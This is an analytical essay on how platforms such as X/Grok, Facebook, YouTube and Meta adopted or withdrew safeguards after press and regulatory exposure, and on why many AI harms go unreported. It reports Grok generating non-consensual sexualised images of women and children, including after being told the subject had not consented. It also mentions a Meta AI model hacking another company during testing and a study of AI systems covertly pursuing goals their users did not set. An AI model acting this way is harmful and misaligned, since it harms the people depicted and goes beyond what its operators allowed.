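In January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members were making such images with Designer, a Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft then added protections. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that these included a stronger filter on users' text prompts. Microsoft's code of conduct already banned sexual images made without consent, so the journalists had exposed a gap in enforcement.

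X blocked searches for Swift's name. It soon restored them and promised to stay vigilant, the Columbia Journalism Review recounted. The block was an exception in Ananny and Gillespie's sense, since it protected one famous woman for a few days. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* described how people organised and made abusive material on Telegram, then distributed it on X, where two years later users could both make and distribute it.

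### The warnings of 2025

404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites the article. On August 4, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and short-video generator with a "Spicy" setting that allowed nudity. A reporter for The Verge tried it the next day and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. She noted that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against this.

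Fifteen organisations wrote to the FTC and the attorneys general on August 14. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), acknowledged that xAI did not offer the Spicy setting for real photographs that users uploaded. But they warned that xAI could lift that limit at any moment, and that this "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They also criticised the age check, which preselected the birth year 2000 on phones.

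The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should have made X examine the same risk, because it requires very large platforms to anticipate and reduce the risks of their own services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of the three annual reports X had produced under this law mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. She also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

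### How many images

In late December 2025, X let users edit any picture posted on the platform with one click. They could ask Grok to undress the person in a photograph or put them in a bikini, and the chatbot's account posted the result publicly. Use took off on December 29 and grew again on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

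Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5. The New York Times published an article by Conger and colleagues on January 22, the same day the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

| | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
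|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 chosen at random | Sexualised, realistic images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also used an AI tool to classify its sample. But the CCDH counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days than the Times, and treated any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. These differences could account for much of the gap between the two totals.

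CCDH's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate based on 101 pictures in its sample. Given sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any errors in judging age. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH did not claim this, and its definition included children in swimwear. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That share is higher than CCDH's partly because it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexual.

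CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so nobody can tell from its data how many people had consented. Some of the pictures may show imaginary people, or adults who wanted an edited photograph of themselves. Even if only one in ten of the three million pictures was made without consent, that would be 300,000 pictures in eleven days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because videos take more work to make than pictures.

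X was also slow to take the pictures down. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15. One was an edited version of a child's "before-school selfie".

### January 2026

X at first put the responsibility on users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Reporters who asked about the images received only the reply "legacy media lies" (Associated Press, *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*, 2026). The Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026), but the chatbot normally writes that account's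 posts, so this may not have been a company statement.

The dates below come mainly from Ofcom, the British communications regulator; Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*; and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Ofcom contacts X. The European Commission calls the images illegal. France has just opened an investigation. | |
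| January 8 | | Only paying users can make images with Grok on X |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | California announces an investigation | Grok's account can no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. X blocks the creation of such images where they are illegal. |
| January 16 | California sends a cease-and-desist letter | |
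| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

On January 5, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). India also opened an investigation, the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI.

Pressure from governments is the likely cause of X's restrictions. X took its strongest step within four days of the first national block, and it limited part of that step to places where the images broke the law. Victims' complaints and press reports had first drawn the regulators' attention. The large estimates cannot have caused the restrictions, because the Times and CCDH published them eight days after the second restriction.

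X also had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that engagement over the previous days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

### What the restrictions left open

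The January 8 limit sharply cut the number of images, but paying users could still make them. xAI justified the limit on the grounds that paying subscribers are not anonymous. The January 14 measures covered all users of Grok on X, but not Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports the next day that even the ban on X was not yet working.

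The Independent carried a report in which nine Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), including 31 in which the journalists had described the subject as especially vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything.

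The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of the three produced an image. This is the best evidence that xAI could have prevented the harm with existing methods. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test does not show whether Grok would have made the kinds of image that American law most clearly forbids.

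Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's announcement, which Ofcom had called "a welcome development". The flood of public images stopped, but *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated material was still on Grok's platform. In September, the Canadian Center for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). The New York Times found that users were also sharing abuse images on X that the authorities had previously flagged.

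### Musk's defence and free expression

X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. TechCentral.ie reported that Musk defended Grok's adult setting by saying it allowed only upper-body nudity, as R-rated films do in the United States. The comparison works for invented characters but not for real people, because actors agree to appear in films and the women in the edited photographs had not consented.

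Musk has also denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. CCDH's count is consistent with his denial because it included children in swimwear. However, a survivor of child sexual abuse contradicts him, alleging that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

Restrictions like these limit some lawful expression. A ban on showing real people in bikinis also stops an adult from editing her own holiday picture or a cartoonist from mocking a minister. But satire can explain only a little of what happened in January. AI Forensics found public figures in 6% of the images, and only about a third of those were politicians. The objection about lawful expression is stronger against the national blocks, which cut people off from all of Grok's other functions.

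American officials have pressed the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. The US government has also joined Musk's challenge to a €120 million fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, though the fine concerns transparency, not Grok.

People who study X also have free-expression complaints. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) reported that the US government has sanctioned CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, over earlier research on hate speech on X. Musk sued CCDH in 2023. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending in January 2026. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) reports that X also blocked research into sexualised images by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Outsiders cannot produce estimates like those of January without collecting images from X.

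### Investigations and laws by December 2026

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on Grok by early December, almost eleven months after the surge. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is more, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site in Britain. On October 14 it narrowed its inquiry to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, a fault that had little to do with Grok. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, so the inquiry did produce one clear safeguard.

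British law also has a gap similar to the one in X's restrictions. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can act more easily on images posted on X than on images someone makes alone in an app. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has opened its own investigation. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

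The EU banned AI "nudification" tools, effective the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best remedy when the Commission had not yet enforced its existing rules. Her doubt is reasonable in X's case, because X had a legal duty to assess Grok's risks before anyone was hurt. But the DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large services, and a ban can also cover small apps made solely for nudification.

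The US Senate has passed a bill that would let victims sue over such images, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to the activist site YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026). The Take It Down Act of 2025 already makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined one forum where people ask others to make sexual images. After Congress passed the Take It Down Act, requests rose above a statistical estimate of their level without the law. The evidence is weak, because the study compared only ten boards and the increase was temporary, but it suggests that punishing people who share the images may not reduce demand, at least at first. X's January 8 limit restricted supply instead, and the number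 of images fell immediately.

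## What the cases share and where they differ

X restricted Grok about ten days after the surge of sexualised images began. Most of the other companies also announced a safeguard within a month of an exposure, though the warnings had often come much earlier. The table gives the dates for all seven cases, using the day the company announced each safeguard. For the two cases that involve several companies, it covers only ChatGPT in Italy and Character.AI among the chatbots that teenagers confided in.

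| Case | First known warning | Exposure | First safeguard | Warning to exposure | Exposure to safeguard | Who exposed the harm | Did the company already know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2011 | December 11, 2015 | April 2014, then March 2018 | About 4 years | 20 months before, then 27 months after | The Guardian | Yes, about the sharing of friends' data |
| Facebook in Myanmar | November 2013 | March 2018 | April 2018 | Over 4 years | About 1 month | UN investigators | Yes, from activists |
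| Instagram and teenagers | By 2019 | September 14, 2021 | September 27, 2021 | About 2 years or more | 13 days | A former employee and the Wall Street Journal | Yes, from its own research |
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 20, 2023 | March 30, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | 10 days | 29 days | The Garante, after press reports | In part |
| Character.AI | Unknown | October 22, 2024 | October 23, 2024 | Unknown | 1 day | A bereaved mother's lawsuit | Unknown |
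| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | February 20, 2026 | February 26, 2026 | 8 months | 6 days | Journalists and unnamed insiders | Yes, from its own reviewers |
| Grok | May 2025 | December 29, 2025 | January 8, 2026 | 7 months | 10 days | Victims and reporters | Reporters and consumer groups had warned publicly |

In at least four of these cases, the company knew of the problem before the public did. Companies therefore seldom learned anything new from exposure, which mattered mainly because it made it harder for them to do nothing. Cambridge Analytica fits this pattern only partly. Facebook knew by 2014 that apps were taking friends' data without consent, but it may not have learned that Kogan had sold such data until around the time of the Guardian's story. According to the securities regulator's complaint, quoted by NYU Law, Facebook was aware of the sale by December 2015.

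The short gaps between exposure and the first safeguard make the companies look more responsive than they were, because that safeguard was often small. Character.AI announced a pop-up and better filters the day after the lawsuit, but took another thirteen months to end open-ended chat for minors. Instagram paused an unreleased product within two weeks, but Meta took nearly five years to accept a binding limit on teenagers' time. The choice of cases also exaggerates how responsive companies are, because it leaves out scandals that changed nothing, and the Guardian's 2015 story was nearly one of those.

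### Bad press and rule changes

Seven cases are too few to show how often press criticism leads to new rules. In 2024, researchers based mainly at the University of Zurich published a broader test. They collected articles that 26 American and British news outlets published between January 2005 and January 2021, and kept 19,560 that named Facebook, Twitter or YouTube in the headline and dealt with it as a company. Software classed about a third of the articles as negative, most of them about Facebook. The researchers also collected 252 changes that the companies had made to their public policies since 2007, leaving out cosmetic edits. Facebook made 126, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

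For each platform, the researchers added up the negative coverage since its last policy change and tested whether a larger total made the next change come sooner. They reported the results as hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that an event will happen in the next short period, such as a week, if it has not happened yet. A hazard ratio is the number that multiplies this chance when another quantity, such as the coverage total, rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no effect, a ratio above 1 means the event tends to come sooner, and a ratio below 1 means it tends to come later.

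Negative coverage had a hazard ratio of 1.06, so each extra unit raised the chance of a policy change by 6%. If the effect compounds, as the model assumes, ten extra units multiply the chance by about 1.8. A platform with a 5% chance of changing its policies in a given week would then have a chance of about 9%.

The effect was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous policy change and lasted for about 32 weeks. The researchers found no sign that policy changes had caused bad press in the following month. They also found no evidence that a company's profits altered its response to criticism, although they had expected this. Articles about a platform's policies had no stronger effect than negative articles in general. The researchers say their study cannot prove cause and effect. It covers only large English-language outlets, so it reveals little about countries such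 as Myanmar.

Regulatory pressure had a hazard ratio of 0.87, which would mean that it made policy changes less likely. If that effect compounded too, ten units would cut the chance of a change to about a quarter of its original level. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the FTC's orders or Taiwan's fines, but the researchers counted news articles that mentioned regulatory action against a platform, not the orders or fines themselves. Many of those articles were probably negative as well, and it is statistically difficult to separate the effects of two measures that rise and fall together.

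A company might also wait once a regulator becomes involved because its lawyers want to know what the regulator will demand before they rewrite a policy. That can take more than a year. The FTC announced its settlement with Facebook sixteen months after the Cambridge Analytica reports of March 2018. Much of what regulators obtain would not appear in the study's data, which covers terms of service, privacy policies and, for Facebook and Twitter, community guidelines. A company can appoint an outside assessor or verify its advertisers without changing any of these documents.

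The study also counts policy changes without evaluating them, so a platform that loosened a rule after bad press would count as responsive. The result for negative coverage therefore supports the claim that companies revise their policies sooner under criticism, but it doesn't show whether users were any safer afterwards.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Facebook made about nine policy changes a year in the period the researchers studied. If those changes had come at random, there would have been a roughly even chance of one in any given month, with or without a scandal. When a safeguard soon follows an exposure, the timing is therefore weak evidence that the exposure prompted it, unless the safeguard also closely fits the complaint.

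Some measures closely matched what outsiders had raised. Meta deleted the passages on romantic chats with children that Reuters had asked about, and Facebook removed the Myanmar military's disguised entertainment pages on the day the New York Times exposed them. Character.AI's first measures also matched the complaint against it, but the lawsuit probably affected only their timing.

Companies' explanations of their own decisions are most useful when they are awkward for the company. Character.AI credited critics and regulators for its ban on open-ended teen chat, although it could have presented the ban as its own idea. Luka denied that Italy's order had anything to do with the end of erotic role play, but a company has an obvious reason to deny that a regulator changed its product.

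*Mark Zuckerberg Finally Speaks Out About Cambridge Analytica Crisis* (Kopytoff, 2018) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Facebook had taken "the most important actions" years earlier. The claim was convenient, but it was true of the 2014 limits on friends' data. Zuckerberg then added new steps. According to the text published in the Benton Institute's *An Update on the Cambridge Analytica Situation*, Facebook would ban developers who refused a thorough audit and notify people whose data an app had misused. Facebook's *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018) presented these steps as a response to the scandal. The press can therefore take credit for the new steps, but not for the 2014 limits, which were probably more important.

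There is often evidence that a company was planning a change before the reporting or investigation, which weakens the case that outside pressure caused it. OpenAI had started documenting its legal basis for training ChatGPT two months before Italy's order, and says it relaxed its rule for calling the police some time before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private seven weeks before the Journal published the leaked research. Outsiders usually learn of such plans only from the company, so the dates are somewhat suspect unless a document supports them.

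Comparing a company with its rivals also helps test whether a scandal led to a safeguard. If several companies introduce the same safeguard at about the same time, a new law or an industry trend may explain it better than one company's scandal. Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta all adopted or agreed to software for estimating age between late 2025 and August 2026, so it would be a mistake to credit those measures to any single lawsuit. By contrast, rivals' image tools already refused to undress real people, so an industry trend does not explain why X waited until January 2026 to add its restrictions to Grok.

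The Zurich researchers found that a platform was less likely to change its policies when a competitor had done so since the platform's own last change (hazard ratio 0.68), so platforms did not generally imitate each other quickly. But the data end in early 2021, before any of the chatbot cases.

By these tests, the evidence that exposure caused the safeguard is strongest for Meta's removal of the chatbot passages, the October 2018 removals in Myanmar and Character.AI's ban. The evidence is good for the pause of Instagram Kids and the limits on Grok, but weak for OpenAI's referral criteria.

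### The YouTube boycott of 2017

Advertisers can change a platform's behaviour faster than most regulators can, because advertisers fund it. In 2017 one newspaper reported on the same problem on YouTube twice in five weeks, and Google, which owns YouTube, responded very differently the second time.

On February 9, The Times (2017) reported that a commercial for the Mercedes E-Class had appeared on a video that praised jihad under the flag of Islamic State. An ad for the hospice charity Marie Curie had appeared on a video from the neo-Nazi group Combat 18. The companies had not chosen these videos, because they bought "programmatic" advertising, in which software instantly auctions each advertising slot using the viewer's browsing history. An advertiser who wants to reach people interested in cars pays to reach a particular person and may never know what that person is watching. Companies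 relied on blacklists to keep their ads off extremist pages, but the lists often failed. Whoever posted a video usually received 55% of the advertising revenue, so some of the money may have gone to extremists.

Google removed some of the videos, said it would review the others and noted that advertisers could choose to avoid content they considered inappropriate. A newspaper investigation about two years earlier had found British brands advertising on websites devoted to child abuse, so the problem is unlikely to have surprised Google.

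The Times published more examples in March, and this time the advertisers left. MarTech's *Timeline* follows the next few days:

- On March 16, the Guardian newspaper said it had withdrawn its advertising, and it emerged that the British government had summoned Google.
- The next day, Google promised to give brands more control.
- On March 20, Google's head of European business apologised.
- On March 21, Google announced the new controls.

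CNN (2017) lists the British government and the advertising group Havas among those that halted their Google ads. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed on March 22, and the boycott eventually included more than 250 advertisers.

Schindler (2017), Google's chief business officer, set out the changes in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*. Google would stop running ads on potentially objectionable content by default, and advertisers could block particular sites and channels across all their campaigns at once. Google would hire "significant numbers" of people to review videos and aimed to settle advertisers' complaints within hours. On April 6, YouTube stopped paying channels with fewer than 10,000 views and began reviewing the others before they could earn money.

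Some of these changes were under way before the boycott. Google had been developing a way to remove ads from individual web pages since 2015, and YouTube had started an audit of its advertising data in February. But the new default setting addressed the advertisers' complaint so directly, and came so soon after they left, that the boycott almost certainly caused it or brought it forward.

Google's immediate loss from the boycott was small for a company of its size. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T, Verizon and other advertisers flee Google over offensive YouTube videos* (2017) estimated that it could reach tens of millions of dollars that year, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion. Investors may have worried more about the boycott spreading, and one analyst stopped recommending Alphabet's shares. The advertisers had mixed motives. AT&T and Verizon were building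 advertising businesses to compete with Google's, and an executive at one advertising firm called the boycott a "pile on" by marketers who wanted leverage.

*Empire and the megamachine* (Hill, 2019) compares the boycott with the US Senate's hearings on Russian propaganda that autumn. By March 31, within the month, Google had given advertisers safer defaults and three new categories of content to avoid. The Senate hearings came more than a year after the first reports of Russian activity, and the companies then offered the senators much the same measures: more reviewers, machine learning and transparency tools. Hill notes that advertisers provided at least 85% of the companies' earnings.

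The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because the advertisers wanted something easier. Google could satisfy them by moving their ads to other videos, while the senators wanted platforms to recognise foreign agents who posed as Americans. But Hill also describes a campaign that used advertisers' influence to help people who lacked it. In 2013, women's groups contacted companies whose ads appeared beside images of violence against women on Facebook. Within weeks of the campaign going public, Facebook acted on material it had previously been unwilling to moderate. Hill asks whether groups that matter less to advertisers, such as Burmese speakers, must take the slow route through civil society and the courts. The activists who began warning Facebook about Myanmar in 2013 did have to take that route.

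A safeguard designed for advertisers protects brands first. Google's new settings, for example, could remove ads from a hateful video but leave the video online. YouTube went further in June 2017, deciding to put warnings on inflammatory religious and supremacist videos and turn off their comments, even if the videos broke no rules. The advertising controls also reduced the income of people who had done nothing wrong. According to Hill, educational and LGBTQ channels were especially likely to lose income because their videos could fall into categories such as "sensational and shocking" or "sexually suggestive".

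The controls also did not permanently solve the advertisers' problem. Most advertisers returned, but in April 2018 Fortune (2018) reported that ads had again run on extremist content. Some companies, including Under Armour, paused their spending again.

It has since become harder for advertisers to act together. In 2025 and 2026, the FTC obtained orders against the six largest advertising agencies. It considered their shared "brand safety" standards unlawful collusion that had cut off money from disfavoured political views. Havas, which had halted its Google ads in 2017, was the last of the six. The orders forbid the agencies from agreeing on such standards with one another. An individual advertiser can still leave a platform, as AT&T did, but it may have less influence alone. The FTC's complaint and the losses of LGBTQ channels raise a similar objection from opposite political sides, that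 advertisers are not accountable to anyone for the speech they discourage.

### Promises a company can take back

Google could have withdrawn its new controls at any time, but its customers gave it a reason to keep them. Companies are more likely to withdraw voluntary safeguards when they have no such customers. Meta's fact-checking programme shows that a company can drop a safeguard when the pressure that produced it reverses.

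Facebook launched the programme on December 15, 2016, about five weeks after Donald Trump's first election victory (Farber, 2016, *How Facebook Is Cracking Down on Fake News*). Critics were then accusing the company of having spread false stories during the campaign. Mosseri, who was in charge of Facebook's main feed, explained the procedure in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (2016). Facebook would use reports from users and other signals to pick out suspicious stories and send them to outside fact-checking organisations. If the fact-checkers judged a story false, Facebook would mark it as disputed, link to an explanation and warn anyone who tried to share it. The story might also appear lower in the feed, and nobody could pay to promote it.

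Zuckerberg ended the fact-checking programme in the United States on January 7, 2025. In the video announcing the change, transcribed in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025), he said that after the 2016 election "the legacy media wrote nonstop" about misinformation and that Meta had tried in good faith to address the concern. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he was explaining why he no longer wanted the safeguard, but his account fits the timing. *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme* (Lacourt, 2025) also traces the programme to the accusations of 2016.

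He said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, but he offered no figures on bias. His broader point about errors was stronger, because a system that wrongly removes even 1% of posts affects millions of people. Politics also mattered. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told Fox News the same day that there had been heavy political and social pressure for more moderation, and that a new president who defended free expression gave the company a chance to change course. A company may remove a safeguard it added in response to criticism once the other side objects.

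Meta cut back other safeguards at the same time. Its software would search only for illegal content and serious violations, and the company would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff," but said Meta would also remove fewer innocent posts. Facebook had relied on user reports in Myanmar too, and later admitted that people there reported little of the harmful material.

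Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, modelled on X's system. Users write notes about posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) examines the results Meta announced after a year and a half. More than 1.4 million contributors had produced over 50,000 published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026.

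Meta also says that on a given day it labels twice as many posts through notes as it did through fact-checkers. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the figure was 20.5%. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

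Both Meta and Mantzarlis may be right, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. A sample of posts picked by fact-checkers will always favour fact-checkers, and some of the other posts that volunteers labelled may have deserved a label just as much. But Meta's total doesn't measure how harmful the labelled claims were, and the low rate for AFP's sample suggests that volunteers are missing claims that professionals thought worth checking.

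On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there. Its Oversight Board, a partly independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. The board said the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and could contribute to real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP, one of Meta's paid fact-checking partners, wrote the article. The board urged Meta to use both methods, but the company has set no date for a decision.

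Meta could not end the FTC's 2019 order simply by announcing a change. It has spent years in court over who may change the order, and must obey it in the meantime. Under the teen settlement, state officials can likewise ask a judge to enforce the company's promises. So someone outside Meta has the standing to object if a safeguard disappears. Nobody had that standing when Facebook reduced its moderation in Myanmar or when Meta dropped its American fact-checkers.

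Enforceable duties also have drawbacks. They take much longer to obtain, and alleged breaches can go unpunished for years, as those the FTC alleged in 2023 have. Courts can also cancel them, as the Court of Rome cancelled OpenAI's fine and the accompanying publicity campaign. It is often more practical to get a voluntary measure quickly and make it binding later. New Mexico's court partly did this when it barred Meta's chatbots from romantic exchanges with minors, a year after Meta had promised to train them to avoid the subject with teenagers.

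A binding agreement may end sooner than a voluntary one. Facebook's voluntary fact-checking in the United States lasted just over eight years, while the binding two-hour limit on teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook will expire after five years unless Meta's rivals accept equivalent rules.

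## The harms that this way of working misses

In all seven cases, somebody made the harm public. A comparison like this can't include harms that nobody exposes, even large ones. A harm generally prompts a safeguard only if someone notices it, traces it to the product, and documents it well enough to convince a stranger. The evidence must then reach an audience the company fears, such as a newspaper's readers, a court, a regulator or advertisers. If any of these steps is missing, the company is under little outside pressure to prevent the harm.

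### What each condition filters out

People notice a sudden injury more easily than a slow one. An adult who gradually stops seeing friends after months of talking to a chatbot may never identify a moment when something went wrong. Outsiders also can't see most of what happens inside a company. In August 2026 Meta said that one of its AI models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The other company might have discovered the intrusion on its own, but if a test goes wrong entirely within a developer's systems, only the developer's staff can report it.

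Harms are hardest to trace to their cause when software makes decisions out of sight. A rejected job applicant seldom knows that a program scored the application, let alone how it scored everyone else. Some harms also have no identifiable victim. If fake articles make a whole population slightly less willing to believe true ones, nobody can sue by showing that they were personally harmed.

Documenting a harm takes time and skill, and the evidence often has to be in a language that reporters and officials can read. Reuters worked with a university law centre to collect its thousand hateful posts from Myanmar. Activists there had already traced and documented the incitement, but for years they could take their evidence only to Facebook's own staff. The company spent far less on safety in countries like Myanmar than in the United States.

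*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters between an AI harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will probably get through. The paper's example of a harm that would probably be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No borrower can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

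### A small loss for a million people

These filters compound, so a large harm can be much less likely to be reported than a small one. Suppose a fault in one app costs 100 people $10,000 each, and each victim has a 5% chance of tracing the loss to the app and getting it reported. The chance that all 100 cases go unreported is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so at least one report is about 99% likely.

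Suppose that pricing software in another app overcharges a million people by $10 each. One customer in 100 notices. Of those who notice, one in 100 traces the overcharge to the software. Of those, one in 100 can document it, and one in 100 of the people who can document it finds a reporter or official who will act. Each customer then has a one in 100 million chance of getting the fault reported.

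| | Large losses for a few people | Small losses for many people |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Loss per person | $10,000 | $10 |
| Total loss | $1 million | $10 million |
| Chance that a given person's case is traced and reported | 5% | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of at least one report | About 99% | About 1% |

The overcharging does ten times as much damage in total, but it will almost certainly stay hidden. It would have to affect about 69 million customers before a report became more likely than not. Doubling the odds at each of the four steps to one in 50 would raise the chance of at least one report from 1% to about 15%.

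The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. In practice, one customer's complaint may lead others to check their bills, so news of a harm can spread quickly. A reporter can also find a fault without waiting for a victim, as Jeff Horwitz did when he bought scam ads on Meta's platforms. But reporters have to suspect a problem before they can test for it, and few editors would assign someone to look for a $10 overcharge.

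### What the incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents give some idea of how strong these filters are. Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles, and human editors check it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions. Most of them submitted articles they happened to read, though some also searched for incidents.

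The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor in which software sorts articles from a news feed. It had about 19,500 entries in early December 2026, according to the OECD. These include both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The software groups articles over four days, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a new event.

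Both databases therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers send the AI Incident Database only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media, and that almost all of these come from English-language reports. The database's editors point out that many scams with AI-generated voices or faces imitate someone people trust locally, so reporting in other languages is needed to record them (AI Incident Database roundup for February to April 2026).

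Famous companies also attract more coverage. When *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) grouped incidents by the company using the AI system, Tesla and Facebook each accounted for 6%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. Some of that imbalance may be real, since a company with hundreds of millions of users is likely to cause more incidents than a small one.

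The definition of an incident excludes many slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used two databases that define an incident as a single event, one of which also requires it to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that dependency and subtle persuasion were probably under-counted. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, rather than from a child.

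Technical failures are also easy to miss if nobody dies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users did not set, argues that news coverage favours novel, emotional stories with measurable harm. It also finds that a report can take months to reach a database.

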